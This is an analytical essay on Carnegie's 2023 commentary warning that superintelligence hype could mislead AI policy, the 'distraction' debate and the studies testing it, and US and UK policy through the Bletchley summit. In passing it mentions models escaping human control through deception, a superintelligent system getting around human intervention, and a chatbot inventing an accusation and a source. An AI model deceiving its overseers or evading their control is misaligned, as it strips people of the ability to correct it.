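# Carnegie's 2023 Warning That Superintelligence Hype Could Mislead AI Policy

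## What the commentary argued in September 2023

On 14 September 2023, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington, published Matt O'Shaughnessy's commentary *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. O'Shaughnessy used "superintelligence" to mean AI that would surpass human abilities across virtually all domains. He thought claims that it would arrive imminently were "speculative and technically disputed". He warned that leaders who gave those claims too much weight could neglect existing AI problems, adopt measures with serious downsides and exclude important voices from the debate.

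O'Shaughnessy is an engineer by training. The Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Matt O'Shaughnessy*, lists a doctorate from Georgia Tech's Center for Machine Learning and research on how AI affects democracy, inequality and human rights. According to his CV, he joined Carnegie as a visiting fellow in July 2022 and wrote there that autumn about how hard it is to agree on a regulatory definition of AI. The views in the commentary are his own, since Carnegie takes no institutional position on public policy.

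### The six months before it

In March 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released GPT-4, then its strongest language model. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories worried about losing control of civilisation, and also about propaganda and the automation of jobs.

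Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Fortune (2023) saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules, though federal agencies had promised to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer protection laws. Six days later, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Altman and two colleagues described superintelligence as well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and proposed an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman also signed a one-sentence statement released on 30 May by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The statement called for the world to treat the risk of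 extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

On 21 July the Biden White House announced voluntary pledges from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 4 September the UK government set out its aims for an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. O'Shaughnessy saw talk of superintelligence spreading from Silicon Valley into these government efforts. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting company heads, and the subject had come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council.

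### Four doubts about superintelligence

Much of the urgency in 2023 came from scaling, which means improving AI models by training them with more data and computing power. O'Shaughnessy accepted that scaling had produced systems that stunned even experts, and he was almost certain that incremental gains would continue. But he wrote that the history of machine learning "is littered with short-lived trends", and that nothing guaranteed this one would last. As evidence that it might already be faltering, he cited Altman's remark that OpenAI might not begin training its next model for "some time", and he concluded that new technical breakthroughs were needed. The remark is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a company can also delay training because it lacks chips or is still testing its last model. Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI was short of processors and had spent more than six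 months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it.

Even if scaling could keep working, developers might not be able to sustain it. They might run out of high-quality online text. They had secured computing power through deals with the largest cloud companies, and some had changed their business models to put hundreds of millions more dollars into training. O'Shaughnessy doubted that they could keep this up, especially if investors lost enthusiasm for generative AI, which produces text, images and sound.

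O'Shaughnessy also thought the method itself had deep flaws. Models that reproduce statistical relationships in huge amounts of data still fabricated basic facts, gave unreliable answers to simple prompts and could not cope with unfamiliar events. At the May hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar had described how she and her staff asked ChatGPT to draft a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the draft directed voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. O'Shaughnessy expected reliability to improve gradually, but many computer scientists believed that provably reliable systems would require fundamental breakthroughs, which might never come.

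Finally, O'Shaughnessy doubted that breathtaking performance on some tasks meant that general, human-like intelligence would follow. He wrote that the phrase "artificial intelligence" encourages this assumption by inviting people to project human qualities onto algorithms. As a counterexample, he noted that massive investment in self-driving cars had yet to pay off, even though generative AI had surprised experts with its creative work. He expected emotional intelligence and leadership to be harder still for AI.

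O'Shaughnessy wrote that nobody could conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, and he likened the problem to predicting whether China will invade Taiwan. The comparison is a little awkward for his argument, because governments spend heavily to prepare for a war over Taiwan that they cannot predict. To conclude that policy should not be built around an unproven possibility, he also needs to show that it is unlikely or that acting early does little good. He argued mostly that superintelligence is unlikely.

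He wrote about superintelligence throughout and never discussed extinction directly. He questioned whether such systems will arrive, but didn't address how dangerous they would be if they did. He also said nothing about biological weapons or cyberattacks, where a model well short of superintelligence might help an attacker. He described "safety", the theme of the British summit, as a term often associated with fears of superintelligence, but the example the UK government gave on 4 September was the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity.

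### AI as more "math and data"

O'Shaughnessy described AI as the latest step in a decades-old trend, "the growing role of math and data in modern life". He expected it to be disruptive, and thought it could make disinformation easier to produce and widen inequality without coming anywhere near superintelligence. But he thought most of its problems were "evolutionary", meaning that they continued older problems with data and algorithms. Arguments over the values built into language models repeated unresolved arguments over how social media companies select content, and AI that forecasts crime hotspots brought back the known flaws of predictive policing. The newer algorithms were more opaque, which made errors and bias harder to find and correct, but they raised the same questions of privacy, fairness and civil rights as older ones.

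He was also unpersuaded by the growing autonomy of AI systems, which many people took as a sign of something new. He argued that the celebrated scientific discoveries credited to AI depended on scientists who had recast old problems into a form AI could handle. He expected AI to bring gains in drafting, searching and analysis, much as word processors and search engines had.

Senator Richard Durbin had raised the same issue at the May hearing, asking whether AI was a quantitative or a qualitative change in technology. The experts he had heard from thought it qualitative. Altman's answers that day were surprisingly close to O'Shaughnessy's view. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record, he calls GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and describes the history of technology as one long revolution. OpenAI likewise wrote that the risks of existing systems were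 commensurate with those of other internet technologies. OpenAI and O'Shaughnessy therefore agreed that the AI of 2023 was fairly ordinary technology. OpenAI took this as a reason to leave existing systems to society's usual remedies and save special rules for much stronger ones. O'Shaughnessy thought the usual remedies had been failing for decades and wanted policymakers to start with those failures.

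### Does the concern divert resources?

O'Shaughnessy then posed three questions for leaders to ask themselves. The first was whether concern about superintelligence was drawing resources away from "concrete and longstanding" AI problems. Several other critics also made this distraction claim in 2023, arguing that attention to superintelligence, or to existential risk (human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe), leaves less for present harms such as bias, privacy loss, disinformation and lost work. O'Shaughnessy granted that policymakers could in theory handle both, but argued that in practice they have limited attention, money and political capital, and must choose.

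His main example was the pledges the companies had made to the White House in 2023. He wrote that these applied only to hypothetical models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and largely excused companies from responsibility for the unreliability and economic effects of the products they were already bringing to market, while many were laying off their "responsible AI" teams. He added that this limit mirrored lobbying by companies like OpenAI. In May, OpenAI had argued for exempting models below a high threshold from licences and audits.

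The July text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, contains that limit and names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as models that a new one would have to surpass. But the limit applies only "where commitments mention particular models", and three of the eight pledges mention none.

| Pledge | Only for models past the frontier? | Present harms named |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | Yes | Bias and discrimination |
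| 2. Share information on risks with governments and other companies | No | Societal risks, as a subject for shared standards |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | Yes | None |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find flaws | Yes | None by name |
| 5. Mark AI-generated sound and images | Yes | Users' inability to tell what is AI-made |
| 6. Publish reports on abilities and limits | Yes | Fairness and bias |
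| 7. Prioritise research on societal risks | No | Bias, discrimination, privacy, protection of children |
| 8. Build AI for society's greatest challenges | No | None, though it covers training for workers |

O'Shaughnessy overstated the point when he wrote that the commitments as a whole covered only future models. The pledge to research bias and privacy had no such limit, and even the tests and reports on future models had to cover bias. He was right about the most demanding commitments, since no company had to test, report on or watermark a product it was already selling. The research pledge was loosely worded and set no quantity or deadline. On job losses, the commitments offered only support for training.

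The word "hypothetical" is harder to defend. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, read the July pledges as aimed at frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Strictly, the clause covered only models just beyond the frontier, so it excluded GPT-4 but would include its successor. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), took it to mean the next generation of generative models, which would be the companies' next products. Starting the clause there is better evidence that companies were protecting what they already sold than that anyone feared superintelligence.

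The wording of the pledges had also changed by the time the commentary appeared. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, signed on 12 September, according to the White House. For that round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compared a new model with the signing company's own best model to determine whether the pledges applied. Under the July wording, a company that trailed GPT-4 could have kept improving its models without the pledges ever covering them. The September wording covered such improvements, which moved the pledges further from superintelligence because a modest model could now qualify. The pledges still did not cover products already on sale.

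The administration's work on AI also went beyond the commitments. In the July announcement, the White House also listed a meeting between Vice President Kamala Harris and consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, an executive order against algorithmic discrimination, and coming guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI. This list doesn't show how officials divided their time, but it does make the commitments an unreliable measure of their attention.

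O'Shaughnessy's other example was Altman's testimony. He accused Altman of avoiding hard questions about OpenAI's products by talking about systems the company might never build, and accurately quoted him as saying that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". Senator Mazie Hirono had pointed out that labelling AI-generated images doesn't require a licensing scheme. Altman agreed, and said he wanted licensing as AI approached AGI.

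O'Shaughnessy also wrote that Altman brushed off questions on privacy and copyright, but the transcript is more mixed. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to commit to not training on musicians' work without their consent. Altman said that creators deserved control and that OpenAI was talking to artists, but he never made the commitment. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a national privacy law would be good, and that people should be able to keep their data out of training and delete it easily. When Ossoff asked how this would work for personal information scraped from the open web, Altman replied that he had meant only what users type into the system.

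The senators hardly seem to have been distracted. They asked about elections, jobs, local newspapers, children and languages other than English. Altman called the ability of models to manipulate and persuade one of his "areas of greatest concern". The chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old line of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI, later remarked that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then spoke of causing "significant harm to the world" but did not mention extinction, although this was his best chance to steer the hearing towards superintelligence.

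### Does it justify costly policy?

Second, O'Shaughnessy asked whether poorly understood fears were building support for measures with serious drawbacks. One of his concerns was the US-led restrictions on China's access to semiconductors and other AI-related technology. He thought the Biden administration had so far balanced the benefit of slowing China against the risk of inflaming great-power rivalry. But he warned that a belief in imminent superintelligence could upset that balance and push officials towards more extreme controls. He did not claim that this had already happened.

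The commentary also discussed licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a powerful model. O'Shaughnessy objected in particular to licences required before training, arguing that they would slow innovation by making it hard for small businesses and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, to compete with large companies. Altman had tried to meet this objection in advance. He told Ossoff that the threshold for needing a licence should be set so that it didn't affect startups, researchers and open-source projects. He said the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of computing power, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs.

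O'Shaughnessy did not discuss thresholds when he wrote about licensing, and they create some tension between his first two questions. A higher threshold reduces the burden on small developers, which addresses his complaint about licensing, but it also leaves existing products untouched, which was his complaint about the 2023 commitments. He could reply that rules aimed at particular uses of AI avoid this dilemma. At the hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for such rules, which she called "precision regulation", and resisted the idea of a new agency.

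People could support licensing without fearing superintelligence. Marcus, who told the senators that AGI was not close, also backed licensing and wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Many of his examples were of present failures, such as a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. O'Shaughnessy singled out measures that address only superintelligence, which he thought especially likely to bring high costs and minimal benefits. He did not reject licensing as such. The benefits depend on how likely superintelligence is and whether a licence would make it safer, so someone who thinks superintelligence is more likely than he did could accept every cost he named and still support the rule.

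### Does it exclude voices?

His third question was about who takes part. If leaders see AI as an urgent matter of control, he argued, they treat it as a national security issue and take it to bodies such as the National Security Council, which advises the US president, and the G7 group of wealthy democracies. These bodies focus on great-power competition and the economic security of rich countries. Civil society groups, which had the deepest expertise on AI and civil rights, are not represented there. Marginalised people and less powerful countries tend to be the first left out, and O'Shaughnessy expected economic inclusion to become a lower priority as a result. He also thought the United States would find it harder to prevent a patchwork of conflicting national rules.

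O'Shaughnessy argued that the most influential decisions would be made in the less accessible forums. Events that summer fit this only partly. The White House said it had consulted twenty countries on the 2023 commitments, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, but it called the G7's Hiroshima Process a "critical forum" for shared principles on AI. The British plans also gave his argument some support. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), guidance last updated on 31 October, capped attendance at around 100 and confined the main agenda to misuse and loss of control. Officials did invite civil society, and they left bias, misinformation and mass automation to existing bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, saying that work there was already under way. Defenders could call this a sensible division of labour.

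O'Shaughnessy also argued that a government preoccupied with superintelligence would invite a political backlash at home and lose public trust by seeming not to care about people's everyday economic troubles. Actors were already worried that they would not be paid for the use of their likenesses in training AI, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had warned that mishandling the upheaval from AI could bring a "political backlash" like the one against globalisation.

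## Replies from the safety side and tests of the distraction claim

No published reply seems to name O'Shaughnessy. People worried about existential risk responded to the distraction claim in general, which he and several other critics made in 2023. In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* had told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes the editorial's charge that such talk was "a magician's sleight of hand" that drew attention from the real issues and weakened the case for regulating the industry.

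Four AI researchers, one of them a Google vice president, gave a fuller account of how the distraction would work. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many dangers. People also take cues from each other about what to worry about, so public attention tends to concentrate on the same dangers. Rules written for superintelligence may also suit other problems badly. Limits on publishing AI models, for example, make sense against a rogue AI but could hinder transparency and efforts to prevent monopolies. The researchers objected to making existential risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they didn't want research on it to stop, and they acknowledged that the subject might draw policymakers' attention to AI safety.

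Finite attention alone doesn't show that concern about superintelligence distracts policymakers from other AI harms, though, so the claim needs evidence. A minister who spends an afternoon on superintelligence may take that time from tax policy rather than from algorithmic bias. Worry about one danger of a technology can also lead people to look harder at its other dangers.

### The argument, premise by premise

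Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the distraction claim into a form that people could check. Most of them work at European universities, but Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
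- It lets technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at future AI.

A further premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

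Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives are prominent in the debate over AI, but they were also prominent in debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues add that academics and civil society figures also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

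Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing on how companies frame the discussion. They see limited evidence that companies consistently steer it towards the future, and cite Google's chief executive, who called biased images from the Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. But one response to a public embarrassment is poor evidence about lobbying. O'Shaughnessy had a better example in Altman, who asked the Senate for licences that would not apply to existing models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that companies could cause some distraction if they discussed only systems that don't exist yet and played down current harms. They think this would be risky for a company, because frightened politicians may regulate sooner.

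On legislation, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. They accept that politicians could propose duties that begin only when AI reaches some future capability, but think leaders have not taken this approach. The voluntary 2023 commitments came fairly close, though.

They also reject the final premise, because attention is not always zero-sum. But they admit there may be some trade-offs. Someone concerned with present harms might spend money on removing bias and toxic material from training data, which might do nothing about existential risk. So they deny only that the distraction is large.

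### What Grunewald found in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis by Erich Grunewald for the claim that attention isn't zero-sum, so the two should not count as independent evidence. Grunewald, who works in AI governance, disclosed that he was closer to people worried about existential risk than to those focused on present harms. In December 2023 he compiled five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to AI ethics groups, and a comparison with environmentalism. He thought each was weak on its own. On policy, he counted Biden's executive order on AI as evidence against distraction and the UK summit as weaker evidence for it.

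Grunewald needed a causal model to interpret the search data, because ChatGPT had raised interest in nearly every AI topic. He assumed that general interest in AI drives both interest in existential risk and interest in a topic such as copyright, and that no unmeasured factor affects both. If both assumptions hold, any association that remains after controlling for general interest in AI is the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in the other topic.

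In Grunewald's model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk lowered searches for copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased algorithms, by the same amount. He couldn't distinguish most of the other effects from zero. The copyright estimate slightly supports O'Shaughnessy's claim, but people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI, and Grunewald acknowledged that his model probably omitted important factors.

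Advocates such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained followers at least as fast during and after the alarm of spring 2023 as before it. Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, $1.1 million over two years, compared with an earlier $1 million over three years. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant and longer to change their priorities, so these figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a gradual shift away.

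Some people on the safety side compared the dispute to environmentalism, arguing that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from the loss of birds or habitats. The comparison helped their case less than they had hoped. Grunewald thought that people who care only about local environmental damage do complain about this, but that there are few of them.

### Three experiments with news headlines

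In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on individuals through three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

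Each participant in the three treatment groups read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

Participants then rated several statements about AI. In the first experiment, they rated only capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment participants rated separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it occurred. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

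The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines on participants' ratings. A positive number means a higher rating. The P value in brackets is adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (0.00) | not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
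| Capability to cause immediate harms, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (0.00) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 scale | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 scale | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, although this effect was weaker on the ten-point scale that the third experiment also used (+0.31, adjusted P = 0.25). If anything, the headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. In every group of the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

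One result in Study 2 gave some support to the distraction claim. People who had read about existential risk thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred (β = −0.42), and the adjusted P value of 0.051 just missed the usual threshold for significance. In May 2024, that was a reason to take the claim seriously. But when Hoes and Gilardi asked a larger sample the same question in June, they got a small positive estimate that they could not distinguish from zero. The first result was most likely due to chance. In the text, they write that they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more careful than their title.

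The evidence is limited even for the public. Five headlines are far less exposure than months of news coverage. Rating scales also let people mark every issue as serious, whereas distraction is about which issues people neglect when they can't attend to them all. The first two experiments also collected rankings, but the published analysis concentrates on the ratings.

O'Shaughnessy was concerned mainly with officials rather than the public. A voter can worry about both bias and extinction, but a committee has to choose the subject of its next hearing, and an agency has to decide whom to hire. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, Freire, Nahon and colleagues treat the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim for individuals. They leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise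 and regulators' attention. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

### What legislatures and committees talked about

Several studies describe what institutions paid attention to, but none set out to test for distraction. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of all 18 US state AI committees that had published one. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that appeared in 48% of the research papers they used for comparison. Unfair discrimination was covered in 61% of the reports, privacy in 44%, and worsening inequality or job quality also in 44%.

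The committees still covered these harms thinly, writing in more depth about AI's benefits than its risks, and their recommendations were often vague. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. O'Shaughnessy had feared that attention to superintelligence would push civil society out of the debate, but here civil society was barely represented for other reasons.

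Rachel Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, offers another explanation for the neglect of present harms. She studied the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including the one where Altman testified. She thinks three ideas sidelined these harms: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are doing work that serves the nation. Senators picked these ideas up from industry witnesses and often dropped the witnesses' caveats. Blumenthal, the chair, said he didn't think a pause was going to happen and compared the AI race to a gold rush.

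If Leach is right, optimism did more than fear to protect the companies. But her conclusion depends on how she interprets the testimony, and she is plainly hostile to the industry's claims, so other readers could code it differently. The subcommittee also held one hearing on the future of journalism and another on election deepfakes, which suggests it was still paying attention to present problems.

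Optimism dominates elsewhere too. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed about 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to 2026. Speeches on AI and work became more common but still made up less than 1% of the total in 2026. Among mentions of proposed responses, 55.2% were of investment and help with adoption, 21.8% of regulation or restriction, and only 2.3% of compensation for workers who lose out. Chueri and Törnberg did not measure talk of superintelligence, so they can't tell whether it displaced debate about work.

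Smaller pieces of evidence come from the press and from Africa. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish media after the release of ChatGPT, found that articles on short-term risks increased more than articles on long-term ones. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) found that African governments gave little attention to risks from increasingly capable AI in their strategies and public statements. They gave equally little to democratic erosion and dependence on foreign technology, so neglecting the more speculative danger had not freed up much attention for the others.

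Most institutions hardly discussed superintelligence, so distraction is an unlikely explanation for how they have treated present harms. This is weaker evidence about the places where officials did take the subject seriously. A good test would follow the same officials or their budgets before and after the officials took up existential risk, but none of these studies did that.

### Should policy wait for evidence?

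Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction. People who call existential risk a distraction mostly think the risk is tiny or unknowable, and most people who work on it disagree. He argued that if the two groups agreed on the size of the risk, they would have little left to dispute.

Price thinks that people have to take the risk seriously even if they are quite unsure how large it is. The principle in his title is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow the same principle when they accept a very high rate of false alarms over suspected heart attacks, because missing a real one is so much worse.

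Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk based on commercial aviation, where he puts the rate of serious accidents at roughly one in 10 million flights. Few people on either side of the AI debate would claim to know that the risk of extinction is that low.

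Price's argument directly opposes the end of the Carnegie commentary. O'Shaughnessy allowed that evidence might one day emerge that superintelligence is "more than just science fiction", but wanted leaders to protect other priorities from the hype until it did. He put the burden of proof on those who were worried, while Price puts it on anyone who wants to set the worry aside, because wrongly dismissing it could lead to eight billion deaths. Price also doubts that waiting is neutral, and quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh on how today's decisions about technology can constrain later ones.

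Richards and colleagues had already compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs every other concern, so people can settle the debate without examining the odds. They noted that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, even though an impact could wipe out humanity. Price accepts that tiny probabilities pose a problem but thinks it doesn't arise for AI, because experts' estimates of the chance of disaster are far from tiny. He replies to the complaint that these estimates are guesses by saying that nobody had large trials of *Challenger* either, and that risk managers often have to work with rough judgements.

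Price argues persuasively that the risk deserves attention, but his principle doesn't settle what to do next. A false alarm in an emergency room takes up a few hours and some tests. The harsher chip controls and the licensing that O'Shaughnessy warned about would be a far greater burden. Someone could accept Price's low threshold for taking the risk seriously, fund research and monitoring, and still reject both policies.

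How long it is safe to wait also depends on whether a warning would come in time. Richards and colleagues think it would, because an AI would need a fully automated economy or control of highly destructive weapons before it could do without people, and humans could step in long before it had either. Swoboda and colleagues agree that there will be chances to intervene, but they put little trust in any that come after superintelligence exists, since a system that plans and persuades better than people could probably get around them. They think the useful chances come earlier, when the evidence O'Shaughnessy wanted might still be incomplete.

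### The critics' rejoinder

AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that investigates the social effects of automated systems, responded to the claim that the two kinds of work support each other. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously and that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. They think this "breaks down" in practice because of longtermism, which they describe as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. On this view, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present injustice because the number of future generations at stake is nearly endless. They argue that longtermists therefore cannot treat discrimination or surveillance as comparably important, so these problems will always come second on a shared agenda.

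Loi and colleagues also object that the probabilities used in the arithmetic are opinions rather than measurements, because they come from polling experts about something that has never happened. They add that the method favours dangers with short, easily modelled causes. Human rights violations could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe, and Loi and colleagues find this path to collapse comparably plausible but much less studied. They concede that this suspected bias needs empirical research.

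Their case is strong against a strict longtermist but weaker against Price, whose argument doesn't depend on future generations. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Plenty of people who care about human rights would want a government to look into that risk, and they could want this without ranking every other concern below it.

Loi and colleagues' evidence on influence is more relevant to the institutional question that the experiments left open. They report that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in the effective altruism movement, has directed $336 million to research on keeping AI aligned with human goals. Its fellowship programme also placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before Schumer chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about existential risk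 have money and access, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias or privacy, or that Heinrich neglected either. Their most specific example of competition is within alignment research, where they say that studies of how AI manipulates users' emotions can lose out to work on existential risk. Distraction is more plausible there than in a parliament, because researchers in both areas may be applying for the same grants.

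## AI policy from October 2023 to the end of 2025

### Biden's order and the Bletchley summit

About six weeks after the commentary appeared, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which addressed both very large AI models and present harms. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies did not need permission to start training, but they had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the weights and what their red-team tests had found.

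The order addressed models that could help amateurs make biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or escape human control through deception. Only the last resembles the usual fears about superintelligence.

Much of the order dealt with the problems that O'Shaughnessy called evolutionary. It called for a report from the attorney general on AI in criminal justice, including its use to forecast crime "hot spots", one of O'Shaughnessy's examples. The Labor Department had to publish advice for employers on job losses and on the data they collect about workers. The housing department had to explain how tenant-screening software could break fair housing law. States that used algorithms to run welfare programmes would get a federal plan covering unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer. The order also directed agencies to protect people's privacy with the legal and technical tools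 they already had.

Grunewald counted the order as evidence that policymakers had not been distracted, and its breadth supports that. But it set firmer requirements for large models than for most other things. Commerce "shall require" companies to report on them, whereas the sections on civil rights and workers mostly led to guidance, meetings and studies, and the order only "encouraged" independent regulators to act. This was partly because anti-discrimination law already bound companies and a president has limited power over independent agencies. The reporting threshold was also probably higher than the computing power used to train any model then on sale, so the order's main new duty on AI developers exempted existing products, much as the 2023 commitments had.

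The summit at Bletchley Park opened two days later, and its agenda leaned the way O'Shaughnessy had feared. Of the eight roundtables the UK government scheduled for the first day, three were on misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, while one covered elections, bias, crime and global inequality together. The other four were about what developers, governments and scientists should do. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said the summit had brought long-term risks to the forefront of the discussion, though it also called the event a substantive contribution to governing AI.

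Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It lists fairness, bias and privacy among the issues that need attention, all of which it calls "critically important", but both items on its agenda for future work are about the safety risks of frontier AI. The declaration never mentions superintelligence, and it singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. Participants pushed back against the narrow focus. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks.

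The evidence on whom the summit excluded is more mixed than either side tended to admit. The UK government's guest list named 46 universities, research bodies and civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Carnegie Endowment itself. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also attended, which made the summit far broader than the G7. But the list included no trade union. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, including Amnesty International and the American and European trade union confederations, sent Sunak an open letter. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that they complained the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, such as people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm's decision.

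Some of the groups that were admitted agreed. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, a dozen participants wrote that they were a "limited few" who could not speak for everyone affected. They asked governments to enforce existing law first, and argued that countries without the institutions to deal with current problems would also be unprepared for future ones.

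The summit's second day supports O'Shaughnessy's fear of exclusion better than the guest list does. The summit's most concrete result was a plan for governments to help test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies as parties to the plan. All ten countries were rich. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria had signed the declaration the day before but were not part of the plan.

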